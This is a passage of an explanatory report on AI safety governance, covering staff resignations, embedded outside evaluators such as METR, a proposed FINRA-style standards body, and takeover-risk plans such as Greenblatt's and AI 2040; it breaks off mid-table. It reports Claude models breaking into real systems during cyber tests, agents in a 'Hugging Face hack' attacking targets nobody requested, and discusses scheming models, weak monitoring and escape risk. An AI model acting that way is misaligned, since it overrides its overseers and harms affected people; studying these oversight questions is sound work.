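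The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the opposite choice in late 2025, when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's model, Claude. Carlsmith thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to do useful things such as setting a good example in testing for danger, sharing credible evidence of it and supporting regulation. Some of these could help to slow the whole industry. A slowdown would also need people who know how to make the systems safe, since it would mostly give them time to do that work. He also argues that a person's work at a company can be worthwhile even if the company does more harm than good.

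He acknowledges that colleagues might change his views for bad reasons and that the public might take his job as an endorsement. He negotiated the right to publish without Anthropic's approval unless he is writing about his work there, and would treat losing that freedom in practice as a strong reason to leave. He thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

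Shlegeris usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He thinks one more person adds much less at Anthropic, where many people would already try to install reasonable safeguards. Most of the people he knows who left for reasons related to caution found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and few left mainly in protest.

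The effect of resigning also depends on the type of work. If all ten people in Shlegeris's scenario resigned, the company would lose 1% of its researchers and perhaps everyone working seriously on misalignment, so it would develop AI almost as fast with fewer safeguards. If ten leading pretraining researchers left, the company might slow down noticeably and lose little safety work. Bengio's advice therefore makes more sense for people in Coxon's job than for people in Hubinger's, unless the safety staff have evidence that the public needs and that they can't release while employed there.

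### Shares, disagreement and the lack of an electorate

Employees who own shares are less independent of leadership than the case for giving them authority assumes. Anthropic's listing made many of its employees millionaires and some billionaires, according to CBS News' *“We're racing towards huge dangers,” AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Employees may be more reluctant to stop a launch if doing so would lower the price of shares they still hold, but those who have sold some can more easily afford to resign in protest. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares fall, but a company can't expect that of everyone.

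Staff also disagree with one another. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Wang as saying that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signers made up 8–10% of all employees at the leading developers. Some of the others may agree but have been afraid to sign, but the petition doesn't show that most staff want to slow down, and a representative elected by the whole workforce might want to go faster. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees used their power to bring back Altman after the board dismissed him.

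A developer could give the authority only to its safety staff, but its leaders would still decide whom to hire. Brookings mentions that some companies are tempted to recruit only "true believers", who will criticise less.

The public elects neither executives nor researchers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for cancelling the release but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. Moving the decision from executives to researchers leaves it inside the company. Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that AI will destroy humanity's future, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

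This objection is strongest against letting staff decide how much risk is acceptable. It is weaker against letting them stop work, because a mistaken halt mainly wastes time and money, while a mistaken launch could harm people who had no say in it. Staff could have the power to stop work, and someone who answers to the public could decide when it resumes.

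## The case for outside evaluators and an industry standards body

Leaders, officials and technical staff all have a stake in how safe a developer looks. Leaders want to release the model, officials may want to beat China, and many researchers own shares. Supporters of outside evaluation conclude that nobody should be the only judge of their own work. They want independent bodies to check a developer's claims and report to governments and the public. Someone else could still decide how much risk to accept, without relying on the company's own estimate of it.

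Amodei admits that Anthropic's reporting on itself has limits. The company's model and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026).

Preparing material for outside reviewers can itself help a company find problems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that a search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff assembling transcripts for the non-profit evaluator METR found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself,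 but might not have done so without having to prepare transcripts for METR.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. His second was the Hugging Face hack, in which a large group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as misaligned, could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

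He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about these dangers from the weaker models of that time. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access".
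2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself at once to the first of Amodei's three steps, embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training processes as well as finished models. The later steps depend on them, because a developer that promises to slow down needs a way to know that its rivals are slowing down too. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. A bank can't dismiss its supervisors, though, while Amodei's evaluators would start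 work without a law behind them. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reproduces his argument that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime because legislation takes time.

Altman replied that independent evaluators with employee-like access were "a great idea, and we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all signed September's White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord asks companies to bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, which is a much weaker commitment than letting one work inside the company.

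### What the evaluators can see and publish

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators published, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve evaluators' entire reports.

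The companies feared that evaluators would leak trade secrets to rivals. That fear has some basis, since evaluators may work for several developers and can be hacked. METR reported in its *Updates* that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models earlier this year, though METR believes they accessed nothing sensitive.

The resulting terms vary a good deal. The table draws on CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and on Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

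| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic**, announced 15 October: six people | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto. It can require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public. |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic:** a biosecurity non-profit | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic must approve |
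| **METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI**, 21 July to 11 August: two people, escorted on site | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary. OpenAI could redact it, and the evaluators could not reveal the redactions. |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI**, announced 16 November: six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable. |

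According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture for fear of leaks but says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it. The six METR employees also work separately from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects, and those colleagues cannot see what the six learn.

OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks their access falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

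Apollo's agreement also lets it publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case after OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October. Two of the three blame their dismissal on their contact with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this.

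The terms CNA and Clubic describe don't protect the METR team from dismissal. Anthropic chose METR and no law requires the arrangement, so the company could presumably end it. OpenAI could let its four-month agreement with Apollo lapse without having to dismiss the team.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

METR was reviewing Anthropic's work well before any METR staff worked from Anthropic's offices. For a review in October 2025, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). It acknowledged that its methods would not have held up if the developer had been trying to game the review.

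METR published reviews of two more Anthropic reports in March and May 2026, then examined the company's August report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. One claim is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. Two others are that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment.

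*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the section's argument on METR's behalf. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under terms that predated the employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

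Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples, left out of the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

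The review agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion but still gave readers a reason to worry. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough damage, that conclusion becomes less reassuring as models become more capable. The reviewers could not rule out misalignment. An evaluator who reads only a company's report will also struggle to do so, because the deciding evidence may be in training records that the report leaves out.

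METR has since had much deeper access to study a different question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report and found that the section on this question did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about model use. METR criticized the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated inside the company, using training metrics, test results for unreleased models, and interviews. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they estimated capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

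METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Without outside evaluators, Anthropic alone would have decided whether its models had reached a threshold it had written itself.

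Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. A German translation of the investigation, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, includes METR's warning that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. The lighter October review had no redactions. Deeper access probably gave METR a better answer, but it also meant that more of the evidence was confidential, so the public has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

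### Hassabis's proposal and the financial self-regulator

Evaluators with separate contracts may ask different questions and apply different standards. In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent arrangement, a US-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the essay prompted talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. Hassabis argued that testing must be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous", which favours a body that can change its tests without waiting for a legislature.

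FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation, but it has legal powers that a trade association lacks. The firms and the state divide the work as follows:

- **Rule-making.** FINRA drafts rules with advice from the industry. It must file them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, which approves or rejects most significant changes and can amend FINRA's rules itself.
- **Funding.** Member firms pay fees, so taxpayers don't fund it. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join, and can't escape the fees or the rules by resigning.
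- **Enforcement.** FINRA inspects firms, fines them, and can suspend or expel them. They can appeal to the SEC and then to the federal courts, and the SEC can also bring cases of its own.

In this system, the industry supplies money and expertise while a public agency has final authority. An AI version would need a law making membership compulsory, since otherwise a developer could leave when it disliked a rule. It would also need a federal agency competent to review the rules, but the government's AI testing centre is short of money and permanent leadership. The courts may require such an agency. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with the power to stop a company from releasing models might face the same objection.

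FINRA's record also shows how an oversight body can miss wrongdoing when its authority is too narrow. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud, which he ran through an advisory business outside their authority. (The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too.) An AI body that tested models only before deployment could similarly miss incidents like the Hugging Face hack. The body could cover that gap by sending embedded evaluators into companies, as FINRA sends its examiners.

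Musk has suggested that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have plenty of expertise and little reason to overlook faults. But they also have an incentive to exaggerate faults and look for trade secrets, so a neutral party would have to settle disputes.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

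A developer can't cancel a statutory audit, even if the last one embarrassed it, so Illinois's auditors have a protection that METR's team at Anthropic lacks. But annual audits are slower than permanent access, and a developer may release several models between audits. An auditor could still check whether staff had followed the company's procedures for each model, though too late to prevent a bad release.

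The two methods could work together. Embedded evaluators could warn of problems as they arise, and a yearly auditor could check whether the company acted on the warnings. But Illinois's audits might never begin, because Congress could override state law before 2028.

### Three tests of independence

The arguments over Meta's Oversight Board offer a way to judge how independent outside evaluators and a standards body are. Meta, then called Facebook, created the board in 2020 to review its decisions about which posts to remove. People argued over whether the board's decisions bound the company, whether its funding was secure, and who controlled its membership.

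Meta promised to carry out its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but only to consider and answer the board's advice on general policy. When Meta loosened its rules on hate speech and ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the board could only criticise the changes afterwards as hasty.

METR has less power than that, since Anthropic need not act on its findings. Publishing them can still embarrass a company or give legislators evidence. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants companies to have a duty to fix the faults evaluators find, and clear channels for reporting failed checks to outsiders.

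Outside evaluators need secure funding. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, so it could not take the money back after a ruling it disliked, although the board would eventually need more. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August and doesn't need Anthropic's fees to survive.

Anthropic's first named evaluator is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. According to Clubic's summary, Anthropic requires evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on it, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets that requirement. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have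 no other significant business with the developers they assess.

Accounting has had this problem before. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many such services to the companies they audit.

*Control of membership.* Meta chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board and selected the other early members with them. The board then took the lead in choosing new members, and the trustees could remove a member for breaking its code of conduct but not for a ruling. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators. A public agency could assign them instead, or a developer could choose one from a list of licensed evaluators and keep it for a fixed term. Either arrangement would give the evaluator less reason to fear losing its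 next contract over a harsh report.

METR at Anthropic therefore passes the funding test but fails the other two. FINRA does better because the law gives it a steady income and power over its members, though those members elect part of its board.

### Charges of capture and of a cartel

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, whose leader, Paul Christiano, had been Amodei's housemate and colleague at OpenAI. It adds that people at both organisations have ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI.

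Those connections are a fair reason to want other evaluators as well. But METR publicly challenged Anthropic's reasoning in May, October and November, so it doesn't appear to be under the company's influence. Shared beliefs about AI risk might also make METR too quick to see catastrophe, or less interested in harms such as job losses. Evaluators with different backgrounds could help counter that bias, and biosecurity specialists such as SecureBio's are a start.

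Having too few staff may threaten evaluators' independence more than friendships with a company's employees do. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks six people cannot audit a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. If so, the team will depend on Anthropic's employees to point out what matters. More evaluators would help, but the field consists mostly of small non-profits, and nobody has settled who will pay for its growth.

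METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose limits on access. None of these protections would stop a company from choosing a more lenient evaluator next time, but they would make the change easier for outsiders to notice.

The cartel charge concerns Amodei's second step and any standards body that the leading developers run. Companies that agree to limit how fast they improve their products are restricting competition, whatever their motive, and the biggest ones could write standards that newcomers can't meet. In 1980, for example, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its model electrical code. The proposal to allow it failed by four votes. A plastic conduit maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused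 to give the steel companies immunity from antitrust law.

Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Embedded evaluators avoid most of the legal difficulty, because a company can admit them without making an agreement with its rivals. Shared tests are also easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development, since each company can still improve its models as fast as it can pass the tests. An agreement on pace would be easiest to defend under the FINRA model. A public agency would have to approve the rule after hearing from smaller firms and customers, and could reject it if it protected the leading companies without making anyone safer.

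## The case for dividing the work by how much each actor is willing to do

Every way of dividing safety work requires someone to make sacrifices. Outside evaluators need companies to let them in or a legislature to force companies to do so. A pause requires someone to cover the cost of idle chips and lost sales. Some researchers therefore think that no single division is right everywhere. If governments are willing to make large sacrifices, they can set the risk limit and the pace. If only one company's leaders are willing, the work has to fit within that company's budget and the time its lead over rivals allows. If neither governments nor company leaders are willing, safety work falls to whichever employees care enough to do it.

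Supporters of this view plan for several levels of commitment, because they don't know which one they will get.

### How cautious a developer might be

Buck Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of caution in *Ten people on the inside*. The most careful developer would hold itself to the standard of a safety case. It would accept at most a 1% chance of a model escaping in the first year, or 5% if the model tried hard to get around the safeguards. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting this standard.

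A reasonable developer in a rush takes the danger seriously but has little time to install safeguards carefully. An unreasonable developer in a rush, like the company where the ten concerned employees work, is bad at safety work and won't put much effort into it. At the last level, a war for survival, a developer considers losing control of its AI as bad as losing to the enemy, so it would accept an extra percentage point of takeover risk to cut its chance of defeat by more than one point.

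A company's level of caution affects which safeguards are worth developing. A careful company might accept a safeguard that takes months to build and slows every team, while a careless company would remove it. Caution also affects what staff should work on. If several companies are equally advanced and one is careless, Shlegeris thinks the careless company's safety staff should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe there. People at the other companies can produce research that everyone can use.

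### Greenblatt's five plans

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, applies the same idea to governments as well as companies. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) matches each plan to a different amount of political will, meaning how much the people in charge will give up to reduce the risk. A fifth plan, E, covers a world with almost no effort to do so.

| Plan | Who leads | Time available | Safety work that fits | Risk of AI takeover |
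|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment while capabilities grow slowly and under control | 7% |
| **B** | US government | 1–3 years | A focused safety effort | Presumably between A and D |
| **C** | Leadership of the leading company | 2–9 months | Work on misalignment, then a fast and perhaps "janky" handoff | Presumably between A and D |
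| **D** | A small team inside the company | Little, if any | Spending limited compute on reducing risk, getting safety research out of the models and preparing a plausibly safe handoff | 45% |
| **E** | Nobody | Little, if any | Almost none, so the priority is to raise political will | 75% |

A handoff means letting AI systems take over building and aligning their successors. The 45% figure for Plan D appears in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that briefs policymakers on AI risk.

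Under plans A and B, governments provide time, the scarcest resource. Under Plan C, executives set both the risk limit and the budget, and they must use up a lead that could have helped them win customers. Under Plan D, staff control only part of the execution. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving plans C and D, which makes company leaders and their staff especially important.

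### What more willingness would be worth

The percentages are judgements, because nobody has carried out any of the plans and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against. By July 2026 Greenblatt had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, while his estimate for Plan D stayed at about 45%.

The figures can still show how much might depend on each actor. The overall risk is the chance of each plan multiplied by the risk under it, added up across all the plans. The example below uses Greenblatt's 2025 risk estimates for Plans A, D and E. The risks for B and C are invented, as is the chance of each plan.

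| Plan | Chance of this plan (invented) | Risk under it | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| **B** | 10% | 20% (invented) | 2 points |
| **C** | 25% | 30% (invented) | 7.5 points |
| **D** | 40% | 45% | 18 points |
| **E** | 20% | 75% | 15 points |
| **Total** | 100% | | **About 43%** |

The total would be 36% if B and C were both as safe as A, and 49% if they were both as dangerous as D.

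Now suppose that one actor becomes more willing, which moves ten percentage points of probability from one plan to the next safer one:

| Who becomes more willing | Shift | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| A careless company tolerates a small safety team | E to D | 3 points |
| The leading company's executives agree to spend their lead | D to C | 1.5 points |
| The US government secures more time | C to B | 1 point |
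| Other governments join a strong agreement | B to A | 1.3 points |

The shift from E to D is the most valuable single step, and the calculation for it uses only Greenblatt's risk figures. Moving ten points from D to A would be worth more, 3.8 points on his original estimates or 2.6 on the revised one, but several actors would have to change their minds.

Moving ten points is also much harder in some places than in others. A few employees might persuade one chief executive to fund a safety team, but they are unlikely to produce a treaty. Worlds in which governments cooperate may also be safer for other reasons, such as more competent officials. If so, pushing reluctant governments into Plan A might reduce the risk by less than the gap between the two estimates.

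### How *AI 2040* divides the work between two governments

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, used its scenario *AI 2040* to describe what the most ambitious plan might look like. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Greenblatt is one of its six authors, according to *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the EA Forum.

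The scenario reuses the letters with somewhat different meanings, which co-author Daniel Kokotajlo explains in a July interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. D now means doing nothing to stop the race. Under C, the US regulates as much as it can without losing its lead, which allows a delay of a few months. B adds efforts to hold back Chinese AI, possibly including sabotage. A is a deal with China to slow down, and S, for "shut it all down", stops the creation of new models.

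Under the deal, existing companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba would keep training models. The two governments would agree on a ceiling for capabilities and raise it in both countries at the same time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. There would be no global regulator, so each government would police its own companies. The companies would publish how they train their models so that outside scientists could look for dangerous practices, but customers' use of the models would stay private.

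The governments would decide the goals together and control two resources, compute and time. Companies would carry out the work with far less secrecy than they have now. In the mid-2030s, they would pause development at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it for alignment research. The pause could last until alignment was solved.

Waiting also has dangers. Arms control agreements often collapse. Russia and the US kept nuclear limits for decades, but the last treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The scenario team also expects inspectors to miss about 1.5% of existing chips. The team calculates that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to become decisive, although *Additional research for Plan A* says its members had differing intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

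One reader of the announcement doubted that the companies would stay private. The reader argued that a government would take them over if it believed superintelligence was this dangerous, and would see no reason for a deal if it didn't. The argument has some force, because inspections and published research would already take away much of the companies' independence. But a government can control a dangerous industry without owning it, and a centralised US project might look to China like preparation for a race.

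The governments may not be willing to make such a deal. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the range of individual authors' estimates as 3–15%. Kokotajlo thinks there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the plan goes ahead.

Friedman argues that the US and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still reject the same bargain. China would gain access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which are the concessions the US would find hardest to make. If the US kept a decisive lead instead, China would see the agreement as containment. A concession that makes one government more willing to agree can therefore make the other less willing, and an example that changes one actor's willingness at a time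 leaves out this effect.

Astral Codex Ten argues that an enforced tie would suit China, because it is behind, and would protect the US from a race it can't control. Whether US leaders would accept that trade depends on how dangerous they think the race is. Kokotajlo now favours regulating American companies first and inviting China to match the rules. One possible rule would reserve 80% of a company's compute for serving customers and leave 20% for research and development. He thinks slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they build heavily on American progress.

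### One responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months

*AI 2040* also includes what it calls a very rough draft of an alignment roadmap for a world without an agreement. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and that its leaders will make major sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. But the leaders are still inclined to go ahead, and would accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve their chances of winning.

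The company would prepare until AI tripled its available research labour. After that, staff would guard against models that might be scheming, and get as much safety research out of them as possible. The main pause would come when models were capable enough to take over both AI research and safety work, whether or not anyone could yet trust them to do so. The company would wait until then because more capable models can do more safety research in each month of the pause. It would use most of its lead at that point, but keep some so that its AI systems didn't have to rush after taking over the work.

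Technical staff would do the work, but leadership would have to protect the time for it. The roadmap also recommends using AI labour to win more time from governments, for instance by demonstrating risks or developing ways to verify an international agreement. If this succeeds, governments could end up leading what began as one company's plan.

The authors write that takeover by misaligned AI would still be "arguably the most likely outcome". They also expect real companies to act less reasonably, by raising capabilities too fast and drifting into an unplanned handoff.

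A company could instead stop improving its models and let a rival overtake it, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". This would free all its resources for safety research that the new leader could use. It would also show governments and competitors that the company meant its warnings, because few companies would give up the lead for publicity. The new leader might ignore the research, but the authors warn that an executive who wants to stay ahead has a motive to believe it will. They think company politics would very likely prevent this option, although people may later see it as the obviously moral choice.

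The idea has a precedent in Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which describes an imaginary responsible developer called Magma. Magma might eventually aim for safely automated progress, a long coordinated pause or self-destruction. Until AI greatly speeds up research, though, Magma is supposed to increase its capabilities aggressively. Executives will find that part much easier to follow than the instruction to give up their lead, and a company could do this for years before anyone learned whether it would follow the rest of the plan.

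### Too many conditions

A plan that needs many things to go right will usually fail. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's April 2025 safety plan on these grounds, listing eight conditions that must all hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%.

*AI 2040* has the same problem. Friedman reports that its authors see a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with a 10% chance of getting an agreement, that leaves about a 5% chance of one that lasts a decade without serious impairment. The timing is also tight, because the scenario needs a deal by 2029 and Kokotajlo's median forecast in July for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

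The best remedy is to have alternatives, so that one failure doesn't ruin the whole effort. Greenblatt's plans include some. A company can use its lead to slow down if governments do nothing, and staff can install safeguards that need few resources if the company won't slow down. But preparing for one plan can damage another. Sabotaging Chinese AI would make a deal with China harder to reach, and publishing American research would give away the lead that a responsible company was relying on.

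Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people will probably muddle through, but that their chance of success depends heavily on how many possibilities they have considered beforehand. That justifies publishing the plan, but a government deciding where to assign its limited staff also needs to know how likely the plan is to work. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities and limited inspections of civilian data centres. These would reduce the risk less, but each could be useful even if the others failed.

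### Whether anyone can check commitment

Dividing work by willingness requires a way to tell who is willing. Inspectors who can count chips still can't see whether an official will act on a warning. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that in many of the disaster scenarios in *AI 2040*, the monitoring works but people explain away the alarms. Regulators defer to companies, or decision-makers who want the project to succeed underestimate its risks.

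Supporters would probably reply that the plan relies on incentives instead of good character. If the deal broke down, for example, countries would destroy the data centres built under it, so neither side could use them to race. Friedman thinks this could backfire, because a government that feared losing its data centres might strike first, perhaps after a false alarm. He adds that monitoring can reveal that a government has broken a promise but can't give it a reason to keep one once the balance of power has changed.

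The problem is just as serious inside a single company. Its leaders can promise to use their lead for safety work long before they have to give anything up. Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence of willingness than a published policy, because the company gave up time while rivals were close. But six weeks is a small test compared with a pause of several months, and nobody has seen a leading developer choose to let a rival overtake it.

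### Whether planning for carelessness makes it normal

If experts publish a plan for ten employees with little compute, executives may treat ten employees as enough. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* makes a related objection, that Greenblatt's scheme treats political will as fixed when advocates could raise it. The essay counts 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three who have gone much further. It says that most policymakers did not recognize the danger even after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The author acknowledges an interest in the argument, since the author's think tank does this kind of advocacy.

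The essay quotes Shlegeris as saying that people now know about 40 measures that would probably remove much of the misalignment problem, and that none of them seems very hard. He has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out. That supports the essay's case for pressing companies harder, but it also explains why he plans for careless ones. If the pressure fails, staff will need safeguards that take little effort to install, and they need to start developing those before a dangerous model arrives.

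Greenblatt estimates a 45% risk of takeover under Plan D, which makes it harder to present a small safety team as adequate. But a company can still advertise its low-effort safeguards and omit that estimate.

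## Who should decide when knowledge and incentives are split: what formal models show

The people who know most about a dangerous AI system are often not the people whose interests best match the public's. Economists have studied similar splits in companies and in pollution control since the 1970s, and one recently modeled a developer's compute. These formal models can't settle who should decide on AI safety, because many of their assumptions don't hold for AI development. But they do help identify which facts the answer depends on.

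### When leaders gain by letting safety staff decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) describe a principal, such as a board or chief executive, and an agent who works for it. They can carry out one of several projects that look the same at first. Each side chooses how hard to investigate, and its effort produces either full knowledge or none. Whoever has formal authority then picks a project. A principal who has learned nothing does best to accept the agent's suggestion, which gives the agent real authority without formal authority.

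If the principal hands over formal authority, the agent investigates harder, because nobody can overrule its choice. But the principal loses control, because the agent picks the project it likes best.

Suppose the principal is a developer's leadership, the agent is its safety staff, and the project is a safeguard for a new AI model. Leaders gain 100 if the company adopts the safeguard they prefer and nothing if it adopts the staff's. Staff likewise gain 100 only from their own favourite. Both sides sometimes prefer the same safeguard, and *a* is the chance that they do. *E* is the chance that leaders learn which safeguards are good, and *e* is the chance that staff do. The leaders' expected gain is then:

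- **if leaders decide:** 100*E* + 100*a*(1 − *E*)*e*, minus the cost of their investigation
- **if staff decide:** 100*ae* + 100(1 − *e*)*E*, minus the cost of their investigation

Investigating costs leaders 100*E*² and staff 62.5*e*², so staff learn more cheaply. All these numbers are invented. When each side chooses its best effort given the other's, the results are as follows:

| Chance of agreement | Who decides | Leaders informed | Staff informed | Leaders' net gain | Company adopts the staff's preferred safeguard |
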